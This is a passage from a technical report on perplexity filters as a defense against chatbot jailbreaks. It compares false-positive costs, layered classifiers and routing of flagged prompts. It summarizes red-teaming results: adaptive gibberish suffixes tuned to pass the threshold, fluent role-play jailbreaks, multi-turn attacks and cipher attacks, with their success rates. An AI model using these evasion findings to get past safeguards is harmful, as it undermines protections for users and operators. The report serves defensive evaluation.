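Stronger attacks soon appeared. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) counted an answer as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", so there could be no dispute about whether an attack had worked. They trained three chat models to avoid the word and added a check on each prompt's perplexity. Together, these stopped every standard suffix. When the attacks were adapted to the check, the same defense stopped none of them on one model, 6.7 percent on another and 24.2 percent on the third. Almost all the adapted attacks had lower perplexity than any of the ordinary prompts, so no threshold could have caught them without also flagging every ordinary prompt. The check scored only whole prompts, so the test doesn't show how well a windowed filter would have worked.

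Boreiko and colleagues tested a windowed filter based on their table of word-pair counts, with the threshold set to flag about 0.1 percent of harmless text. They ran five published attacks on ten chat models, using 300 harmful requests. Two of the attacks produce gibberish and three aim for readable text. The attackers knew the word-pair counts and the threshold. The results table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

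| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The July 2023 suffix attack | 28% | About 1% | 24% |
| The strongest attack, also gibberish | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| Three attacks that aim for readable text | 10–22% | 9–16% | 10–19% |

(The published average for the July 2023 attack with the filter is 9 percent, but the ten figures behind it average 0.9 percent, so this is probably a misprint.)

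The filter blocks almost all attacks by people who don't try to evade it, with a very low false-positive rate. It does little to stop attackers who adapt to it on most of these models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests without the filter and 96 percent with it.

The filter hardly affected the readable attacks, but these were much weaker to begin with. Forcing attackers to write readable text could therefore be valuable if the readable attacks available to them are poor. But the adapted gibberish removes most of that value because it passes the filter and still works far better than the readable attacks.

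The adapted strings were still nonsense. On Llama-2-7B, the median word-pair perplexity of the strongest attack fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold of 38,276. That narrow margin suggests that a lower threshold would make the attacker's job harder.

In a test on Llama-2-7B with 50 of the requests, Boreiko and colleagues also compared their word-pair table with filters that use the protected model's own perplexity. The strongest attack succeeded on 90 percent of these requests with no filter and on 62 percent with either kind of filter, so the result doesn't depend on the word-pair table.

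The kind of filter did affect how much computing an attack required. The median attack took about 1.5 times as much computing with the word-pair filter as with no filter, and about seven times as much with the model's own perplexity. On a graphics processor that does 10^14 operations a second, that is roughly 6 minutes without a filter, 9 with the word-pair filter and 39 with the model's own perplexity. Jain and colleagues had argued that any defense that greatly increases the computing an attacker needs is worth having. Boreiko and colleagues see a danger in this, because a filter that only makes attacks take more computing can look secure in tests that limit computing. An extra half hour might discourage a casual experimenter, but it probably wouldn't stop someone who badly wants a particular answer.

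### What a lower threshold buys

Boreiko and colleagues then lowered the threshold so that the filter flagged 5 percent of ordinary text instead of 0.1 percent. The strongest attack then had difficulty exceeding a 25 percent success rate on the same 50 requests. Comparing the two thresholds gives a rough idea of how many more attacks the filter stops when it refuses more harmless prompts.

Take the earlier example of a chatbot with a million prompts a day, and suppose that 1,000 of them carry an adapted attack. With the success rates measured on Llama-2-7B, the results would be:

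| False-positive rate | Attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused per additional attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 0 | |
| 0.1% | 620 | 1,000 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 250 or fewer | 50,000 | 132 or fewer |

The first 280 attacks stopped are cheap, at fewer than four harmless refusals each. The next 370 cost about 49,000 more refusals, or 132 each. If f₁ and f₂ are the lower and higher false-positive rates, s₁ and s₂ are the attack success rates at each, and b is the share of prompts that are attacks, the price of each additional attack stopped is

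$$\frac{(1-b)(f_2-f_1)}{b\,(s_1-s_2)}$$

These attacks would otherwise have succeeded, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if answering one of them does more than about 132 times as much harm as refusing a harmless prompt.

The true number of harmless prompts refused per additional attack stopped may well be higher, because the 5 percent rate applies to eight-token stretches of text, and a prompt contains many of them. At the 0.1 percent setting, the filter flagged about the same share of whole prompts as of stretches, but this may not hold at 5 percent. If the filter flagged 20 percent of whole prompts, it would refuse about 540 harmless prompts for each additional attack it stopped.

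The sample of 50 requests is also small, so a success rate of 62 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 48 to 74 percent. The larger test with 300 requests gave similar results for this model at the 0.1 percent setting, where success fell from 82 to 63 percent. It didn't include the 5 percent setting.

Llama-2-7B also dates from 2023, and it gained more from the filter than most of the other models. Across all ten models, average attack success fell from 89 to 82 percent, so at the 0.1 percent setting the filter refuses about 14 harmless prompts for each attack it stops. For Llama-3.1-8B, it refuses about 100. Even the newest of the ten models dates from 2024, so none of these figures applies directly to a current chatbot.

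For comparison, if the 1,000 attackers used the strongest attack without adapting it, the 0.1 percent setting would stop all 890 or so that would otherwise succeed, while refusing about 1.1 harmless prompts for each attack stopped. The best setting therefore depends on who is attacking. If most attackers copy strings they find online, a high threshold already catches nearly everything, and lowering it adds false alarms for almost no benefit. A lower threshold helps only against people who know about the filter and work to get around it.

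### Fluent jailbreaks

Some machine-made suffixes read fairly well, falling between gibberish and ordinary writing. The test set of Alshaalan and Rodrigues contains many of these, along with harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. For Llama-2-7B, their scores for a filter with 15-token windows imply that it caught about 83 percent of the attacks and flagged about 42 percent of the harmless prompts. Their running-total method caught about 84 percent and flagged about 22 percent. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms than these deliberately difficult prompts, but the filter clearly has to flag far more harmless prompts to catch readable suffixes than to catch gibberish.

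The filter may catch none of the jailbreaks that people write by hand. In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts were fluent texts, such as role-play scenes and hypothetical scenarios. Testing the perplexity filter on each prompt with each model at five thresholds gave 3,000 records. The filter flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

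The 3,000 records are much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would be, because they come from the same 100 prompts run on six models at five thresholds. A prompt that doesn't cross the lowest threshold can't cross the four higher ones, so those four add no evidence. If we count each prompt once, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3 percent for the filter's detection rate on jailbreaks like these, which is still very poor.

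Unlike the usual kind, this filter scored ten-token windows by a ratio, with thresholds from 2 to 10, so the result doesn't directly show what an ordinary perplexity threshold would do. The paper describes another 803 records as "filtered through the token-ratio heuristic" without a signal above the threshold, which is hard to interpret alongside zero detections.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could catch these attacks without rejecting most harmless traffic. They didn't run the filter on harmless prompts, so their test can't establish this. The conclusion is still likely to be right, because Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that handwritten jailbreaks score much like regular text. If the two kinds of prompt have the same distribution of scores, any threshold flags the same share of each, so catching half of the jailbreaks would mean refusing half of the harmless prompts.

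Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, leaving nothing for a filter to improve. Phi-4 answered 24 and Granite 4.1 answered 56, so the average success rate across the six models was 13.3 percent. With the perplexity filter, the average fell to 11.5 percent, and Phi-4's rate fell from 24 to 11 percent. The filter flagged nothing, so these drops must come from differences between runs or in how the automatic judge labeled the answers. This is a good reason to distrust small improvements elsewhere in the audit. None of the other four defenses tested on the same prompts lowered the average by more than 2.7 percentage points.

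The four resistant models were still vulnerable to some fluent attacks. When Pratap and colleagues spread a harmful request over four polite messages, DeepSeek-R1 complied in 75.7 percent of conversations, Qwen 3.6 in 34.9 percent, Gemma 4 in 21.0 percent and OLMo 3.1 in 5.0 percent. They used a different defense in that test, one that monitors the whole conversation. A perplexity filter would have had little to detect, since each message was ordinary English.

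A perplexity filter is justified only against gibberish attacks that have not been adapted to evade it, which it can catch while flagging no more than 0.1% of harmless prompts. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch fluent jailbreaks will flag more harmless prompts and still miss the jailbreaks.

### How common gibberish attacks are

The filter's value depends on how many attacks are gibberish. No one seems to have published a count of such attacks in a working chatbot's traffic, but there is some indirect evidence.

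Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) come closest to a count in *Guarding the Guardrails*. They asked 48 master's students in Rome to attack a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, mostly in Italian, and labeled the techniques used in the resulting 1,364 conversations.

| Main technique | Conversations | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made optimized strings | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
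| Role-play and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Encoding and disguised text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| All conversations | 1,364 | 185 | 13.6% |

Optimized strings had the highest success rate of any category but appeared in only 3.7 percent of conversations. A perfect gibberish filter would have stopped 12 of the 185 successful attacks, or 6.5 percent. If it had also caught every encoded or disguised prompt, the total would have been 25, or 13.5 percent.

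These students may not resemble real attackers. They had two hours each and couldn't run an optimizer, so the only optimized strings they could use were ones other people had published. Someone with more time and computing power might use such strings more often. But students on an AI course probably know more about them than most people who try to jailbreak a chatbot.

Professional testers also seem to rely mainly on methods other than automatic searches for attack strings. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025) drew eight lessons from testing the security of more than 100 generative AI products at Microsoft. One was "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Gradients are the calculations that guide many of these automatic searches. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Willison takes this lesson to mean that straightforward prompting matters more against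 chatbots than the techniques Microsoft's team had used on older machine-learning systems.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that ordinary users' jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. Complexity isn't the same as perplexity, but we would expect many gibberish strings to show up in such a comparison. Attackers also have little reason to prefer gibberish if fluent methods work. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the most successful categories were role-play and templates, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format.

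Expert attacks on well-defended systems are different. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers trying to get past deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and optimized suffixes. Enciphered text can have very high perplexity, so a perplexity filter might catch some of the cipher attacks. That would be a benefit beyond the attacks it was designed for, but it needs testing, and the same filter would probably flag people who paste in encoded data for harmless reasons. The researchers chose the 28 jailbreaks for variety, so the sample doesn't show how often each technique occurs.

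The student figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose one prompt in 100 is a jailbreak attempt and 3.7 percent of those attempts are gibberish. About one prompt in 2,700 would then be a gibberish attack. A filter that caught every gibberish attack would refuse about 2.7 harmless prompts for each one it caught if its false-positive rate were 0.1 percent, and about 240 if the rate were 8.87 percent, as with Jain and colleagues' windowed filter.

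An operator can replace these guesses with a count by having the people who review flagged prompts for false positives also record how many are gibberish attacks. The filter catches nearly all the gibberish attacks that haven't been adapted to evade it, so the count is close to their true total. A low count doesn't prove that the filter is useless, because some attackers may have given up on gibberish after it failed. If the operator removed the filter, the old strings could start to work again, at least on models that don't already refuse them.

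## Using a flag to route prompts instead of refusing them

An operator can apply other defenses to a high-perplexity prompt instead of refusing it, or use the flags in a wider effort to find malicious users, as Jain and colleagues suggested. Harmless users then usually still get an answer, so each false alarm inconveniences them less.

The simplest setups refuse flagged prompts. NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for its guardrail toolkit, presents perplexity checks as a fast alternative to asking a language model whether each prompt is safe, and one that takes little compute. In its example, a request with a gibberish suffix gets the reply "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", and the prompt never reaches the chatbot. A harmless prompt with perplexity above the threshold would get the same reply.

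### Sending the prompt to a second check

A slower, more accurate check can review each flagged prompt, so that the system refuses only the prompts that fail both. Harmless users mostly lose time. Xin and colleagues timed six safety filters on 417 multi-turn attacks, including the checks on both prompts and answers. Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds per attack, OpenAI's moderation service 0.455 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, a general model that reasons before answering, 7.22 seconds. (Their text gives the same numbers in milliseconds, but o3 could hardly answer in 7 milliseconds, so the seconds in their table must be right.)

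Few users would notice the delay from Llama Guard. A seven-second pause from o3 is more annoying, especially for someone whose language or code sets off the filter every time. At just under one cent per attack, o3 would also cost about $9,600 a day to run on a million prompts. Running it only on the roughly 89,600 prompts flagged by a filter with an 8.87 percent false-positive rate would cost about $860 a day.

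OpenAI delays some cybersecurity and biology requests in this way, though it doesn't describe perplexity as a trigger. The user sees a message that additional safety checks may take extra time, and can sometimes retry with a faster, less capable model. If the answer passes the check, it continues.

### Rewriting the prompt

Another option is to have a language model paraphrase the flagged prompt and send the chatbot the new version. An optimized suffix depends on its exact tokens, so it usually stops working when paraphrased. When Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase every prompt, the suffix attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 to 5 percent, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco it fell from 96 to 33 percent, close to the 31 percent without a suffix. Paraphrasing barely helped Alpaca, which answered 95 percent of harmful requests even without a suffix.

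The paraphrases also made answers to harmless instructions worse. Quality on AlpacaEval fell by about 10 percent for Vicuna and 15 percent for Guanaco. ChatGPT occasionally answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

Paraphrasing only flagged prompts limits the damage. If the filter flags 8.87 percent of harmless prompts and each loses 10 percent in quality, the average loss is

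$$0.0887 \times 0.10 \approx 0.009$$

or about 0.9 percent. With each model's own flagging rate for the windowed filter, the loss is about 1.5 percent for Vicuna and 2.4 percent for Guanaco.

These estimates assume that paraphrasing harms flagged prompts no more than others, which is probably too optimistic. A paraphrase can ruin code or a formula, and the test limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, too few for a long pasted document. If flagged prompts lost half their quality, the average loss at the 8.87 percent rate would be 4.4 percent, and the same users would bear most of it.

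An attacker can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues found a string that made Llama-2-7B, acting as the paraphraser, reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string. They had full access to the model and expected the attack to be harder without it. An operator could guard against this by scoring the paraphrase too and refusing the prompt if the paraphrase is still gibberish.

A milder change, called retokenization, leaves the text as it is but randomly splits some of its tokens into smaller ones. It reduced the suffix attack's success from 79 to 52 percent on Vicuna, much less than paraphrasing did. Vicuna's AlpacaEval score still fell from 54.4 to 47.6, and its compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 6 to 11 percent. Retokenization therefore seems a poor choice for flagged prompts.

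### Asking the user or changing models

A chatbot could respond to a flag by asking what the user meant. This suits a typo or an unclear fragment, and requires one extra message from the user. It is less suitable for code or Finnish, where the user meant exactly what they wrote and can only send it again. The system should use a fixed question, because a chatbot that reads the prompt to write its own question also reads any adversarial suffix in it. There seems to be no published test of this approach with a perplexity filter.

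Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's apps rerun most blocked requests on a less capable Opus model, tell the user, and label the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. After that, the original request may trigger the safeguard again because it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation.

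A harmless user whose prompt is routed loses some answer quality, but much less than if the prompt were refused. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored much higher on graduate-level science questions when refusals didn't count as failures, because of answers from Opus 4.8.

Switching to a weaker model works less well for perplexity flags than for Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers screen for dangerous subjects, and a model that knows less about biology can give less help with a biological weapon. A perplexity flag doesn't depend on the prompt's subject, and a weaker model may be easier to jailbreak. If an operator reroutes flagged prompts, it makes more sense to use the model that best resists suffix attacks.

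Operators also have to decide whether to tell users about the flag. Anthropic initially hid Fable 5's safeguards on AI development because, according to an explanation Willison quotes, visible safeguards can be probed and so take longer to make robust. The company later called hiding them "the wrong tradeoff" and made the switches to Opus visible. If a perplexity filter displayed a notice, an attacker could keep changing a string until the notice disappeared. But without a notice, a harmless user can't tell why an answer got worse or report the mistake. A notice seems right whenever a flag changes the answer, and unnecessary when the prompt passes a quick second check.

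### Keeping a record by account

Flags can also help an operator find accounts that repeatedly send attacks. Suppose the operator reviews every account with at least five flags in 100 prompts. If false alarms are independent, a false-positive rate of 8.87 percent would lead to reviews of about 95 percent of harmless users, too many for the flag count to be useful in finding attackers. At a rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than one in ten million harmless users would reach five flags.

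But false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A harmless Finnish speaker would almost certainly reach five flags with the word-pair filter that rejected 68.7 percent of Finnish requests. The operator therefore needs to read some of the prompts before acting against an account, so users lose some privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives, and logs all human access to it.

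Account records can also affect unrelated requests. If an account sends many cybersecurity or biology requests that seem risky, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on every request from that account. OpenAI says a safety notice doesn't mean it has found a violation, but reporting a mistaken flag doesn't immediately lift the checks. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may also temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, written for an earlier coding model, said the company planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. That would be fairer to someone who sends one unusual batch of prompts and then returns to ordinary work.

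### The arithmetic of two checks

If either of two checks can refuse a prompt, their false alarms add up. A plain filter with a false-positive rate of 6.29 percent and another check with a rate of 1 percent together refuse

$$1-(1-0.0629)(1-0.01) \approx 0.072$$

or 7.2 percent of harmless prompts, if their errors are independent. The exact figure depends on overlap, but it can't be lower than 6.29 percent or higher than 7.29 percent.

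If both checks must object before the system refuses, the combined rate is

$$f_{\text{both}} = f \times q$$

where f is the filter's false-positive rate and q is the share of flagged harmless prompts that also fail the second check. If f is 8.87 percent and q is 0.5 percent, the system refuses only 0.04 percent of harmless prompts. In the million-prompt example, that is about 440 a day instead of 88,600.

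The second check's false-positive rate on flagged prompts, q, may be higher than its overall rate, because flagged prompts are unusual and may be harder for that check to classify too. If its overall rate is 0.5 percent and all its false positives are flagged prompts, q is 0.5/8.87, or 5.6 percent, and the system refuses 0.5 percent of harmless prompts. The operator can measure q directly by running the second check on a sample of flagged harmless prompts.

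Two checks can also miss the same attacks. Xin and colleagues attacked Mistral-7B with AutoDAN, which aims for readable jailbreaks, and ran Llama Guard on both the prompts and the answers. Llama Guard missed 33 percent of the prompts and 19 percent of the answers. If these misses had been independent, about 6 percent of the attacks would have escaped both checks, but 13 percent did.

### Why the filter shouldn't be the gate

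Requiring both checks to flag a prompt before refusing it can let most fluent jailbreaks through. If the second check runs only on prompts the perplexity filter flags, those jailbreaks never reach it, however accurate it is.

NVIDIA's *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect* describes a trained detector that converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents the text, and classifies it with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 0.42 percent of harmless prompts and missed 4.35 percent of jailbreaks.

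Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, including 1,000 jailbreaks, and 37 of the jailbreaks are gibberish, the same proportion as in the study of students in Rome. The perplexity filter flags all 37, along with 8.87 percent of the other prompts, both fluent jailbreaks and harmless ones. Suppose also that NVIDIA's detector has the same error rates on every kind of prompt as it had on JailbreakHub, and that its errors are independent of the filter's.

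| Arrangement | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreaks stopped, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 88,600 | 122 |
| Detector checks only flagged prompts | 370 | 117 |
| Detector checks every prompt | 4,200 | 957 |
| Either can refuse | 92,400 | 962 |

Sending only the prompts that the filter flags to the detector produces very few false alarms, but stops only 117 of the 1,000 jailbreaks. Running the detector on every prompt stops about eight times as many. Also having the filter refuse the prompts it flags stops only five more jailbreaks, and refuses about 88,000 more harmless prompts.

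The better arrangement is to run the trained detector on every prompt and use a perplexity flag as additional evidence. For example, a flag could lower the score at which the detector refuses, or send a borderline prompt to a stronger model. How much a flag should count depends on how much more often the filter flags jailbreaks than harmless prompts:

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{d}{f}$$

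Here d is the filter's detection rate for all jailbreaks, including fluent ones. At the 8.87 percent false-positive rate, the filter flags 12.2 percent of jailbreaks in this example, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is a jailbreak by only 1.4. At a higher threshold that flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, it flags 3.8 percent of jailbreaks, and a flag multiplies the odds by 38. The higher threshold is better for adding scrutiny as well as for refusing prompts, because a flag from the lower one is too weak as evidence to justify treating a user much differently.

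### Layered systems in use

Layered moderation, which combines several checks, works well when the check that uses less compute is good at finding the attacks that should go to the one that uses more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, every exchange with the chatbot is monitored by a probe, a simple formula that calculates a harmfulness score from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Exchanges that score above a threshold go to a separate classifier, and the final decision gives the probe's score a weight of 0.55 and the classifier's a weight of 0.45.

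Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe flags exchanges for another check instead of refusing them. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges, but the full system would have refused only 0.05 percent, so about 99 percent of the escalated traffic would have received an answer. The probe flagged harmless science requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but this matters much less when a flag only leads to another check.

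The savings in computing follow from a simple formula. If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first escalates a share e of traffic, the average cost is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

An earlier version used a small language model as the first check. This model needed about a third as much compute as the second check (c₂) and escalated about 10 percent of traffic, so the average compute per exchange was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times c₂, and the small model accounted for 77 percent of it. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the chatbot has already computed. With 5.5 percent of traffic escalated, the average falls to 0.055 times c₂, about an eighth of the earlier version's. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a single large classifier on every exchange. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1 percent to the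 chatbot's compute.

Both the probe and a perplexity filter can reuse the chatbot's own computations, but Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, so it can escalate a fluent jailbreak that is statistically ordinary. In about 198,000 attempts to break the production system, testers found only one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic has continued with this approach in Claude Opus 5, which, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, uses a probe on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

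Different classifiers also catch different attacks. In the December 2025 evaluation by Xin and colleagues, which covered checks on both prompts and answers, nearly every jailbreak technique could be detected by at least one of six filters. This result overstates how useful the filters are, because the six include Prompt Guard, which flagged every harmless prompt. But InjecGuard and Llama Guard, which each flagged about 6 percent of the harmless prompts, did differ in the attacks they caught. On Vicuna, InjecGuard caught every prompt from an attack that disguises requests as coding tasks, while Llama Guard caught 35 percent. For an attack that generates readable suffixes, InjecGuard caught 11 percent and Llama Guard 93 percent.

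None of the six filters used perplexity, so the evaluation doesn't show whether adding a perplexity filter would have caught anything more.

### What perplexity adds to a trained classifier

An operator who already runs a trained classifier has two reasons to consider adding a perplexity filter. The filter takes little compute, particularly if the protected chatbot supplies the probabilities, and its errors may be fairly independent of the classifier's because it doesn't learn from examples of harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. This supports combining different kinds of signal, though they didn't test perplexity.

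The third reason is that a perplexity filter might catch strings that fool the classifier. An attacker can search for a suffix that makes a neural classifier misjudge a prompt, and the suffix is likely to be gibberish unless the attacker also optimizes for low perplexity. The filter might also flag encoded jailbreaks that a classifier misses, though it might flag harmless encoded data too. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a 2025 comparison from the French research center CeSIA, found that LLM Guard, a specialized detector, caught some sophisticated jailbreaks but none that used simple encodings such as base64.

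In the same comparison, however, several specialized detectors reacted to the style of a prompt rather than its meaning. They flagged any question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but often missed a plainly worded question about making a bomb. Asking a general language model whether a prompt was harmful worked better. A perplexity filter would add another style-based signal to detectors that already rely too much on style. The money might be better spent on a general model that evaluates the meaning of the request.

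The number of attacks left to catch is also small. In the earlier example, NVIDIA's detector would miss only about 1.6 of the 37 gibberish attacks each day. A perplexity filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent could stop those, but refusing every prompt it flagged would block about 1,000 more harmless prompts, or roughly 620 for each extra attack stopped. If the detector missed half of the gibberish attacks, that ratio would fall to about 54. Refusing prompts because of their perplexity is therefore easier to justify when the trained classifier misses more gibberish attacks. An operator can test this by running published attack strings through the classifier.

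A trained classifier is also easier to correct than a perplexity filter. To send fewer of Fable 5's biology requests to a weaker model, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, asked a range of experts for feedback, and retrained it. An operator can't correct a perplexity filter this way when it flags a harmless formula or Finnish sentence. The operator can only change the threshold, the reference model or how the filter combines token scores, and each change also affects other prompts.

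Perplexity seems most useful as one input to a trained classifier, where it can help detect gibberish without being enough on its own to trigger a refusal. A filter that refuses prompts based on perplexity alone needs a very high threshold and evidence that it would catch attacks the other checks miss.

### Delays and outages

Even a filter that never refuses a prompt can slow down every answer. NVIDIA measured its GPT-2 filter at 115 milliseconds per prompt with a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. At those speeds, a million prompts a day would take about 32 hours of graphics-processor time, or keep about 24 ordinary machines busy all day if each handled one prompt at a time.

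The chatbot can start writing its answer while the filter runs, as long as the system holds the text back until the score arrives. This wastes a little computing on prompts the system later refuses, but most users notice no extra delay.

Outages are harder to notice. If the system can't reach NVIDIA's detector, or the detector returns an error or takes too long, the system logs the failure and lets the prompt through unchecked, without sending the application an error message. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the detector and combine it with checks that don't depend on an outside service.

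When the perplexity filter is down, letting prompts through is reasonable if another classifier still checks every one of them. Refusing them all would turn a small technical fault into a complete loss of service. But if the filter decides which prompts the second classifier checks, an outage disables both. In that design, the system should send every prompt to the second classifier until the filter recovers, if there is enough capacity. The operator can detect an outage quickly by sending a known gibberish string through the filter every minute and raising an alarm if the filter doesn't flag it.

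### An operating routine

The operator should first run the filter for several weeks without letting its flags affect answers, and record whether other checks also caught each attack it flagged. An attack that only the perplexity filter catches is much stronger evidence for keeping the filter than one that a trained classifier would also have stopped.

Once the filter is in use, reviewers should keep labeling a random sample of flagged prompts every week. The weekly report should give false-positive rates by language and by type of content, such as code, short replies and pasted documents. It should also show what happened to harmless prompts after the filter flagged them, because a delay of a tenth of a second is a much smaller problem than a refusal.

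The operator needs to recalibrate the threshold after any change to the reference model, its system prompt or the traffic. Launching in another country or allowing file uploads can change the false-positive rate as much as a change to the filter itself. After each change, the operator should run the new threshold silently alongside the old one until there are enough prompts to compare them.

The operator should decide in advance when to switch the filter off, because it's easy to excuse a bad rate once the system is running. Suppose the target is 0.1 percent, or about 1,000 flags a day out of a million prompts. The rule might be to review 100 flagged prompts the same day if the total passes 3,000. If most are harmless, the filter returns to silent mode until someone finds the cause. Otherwise, it stays on. A separate limit for each language, perhaps 1 percent, would catch a problem that affects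 too few people to noticeably change the total.
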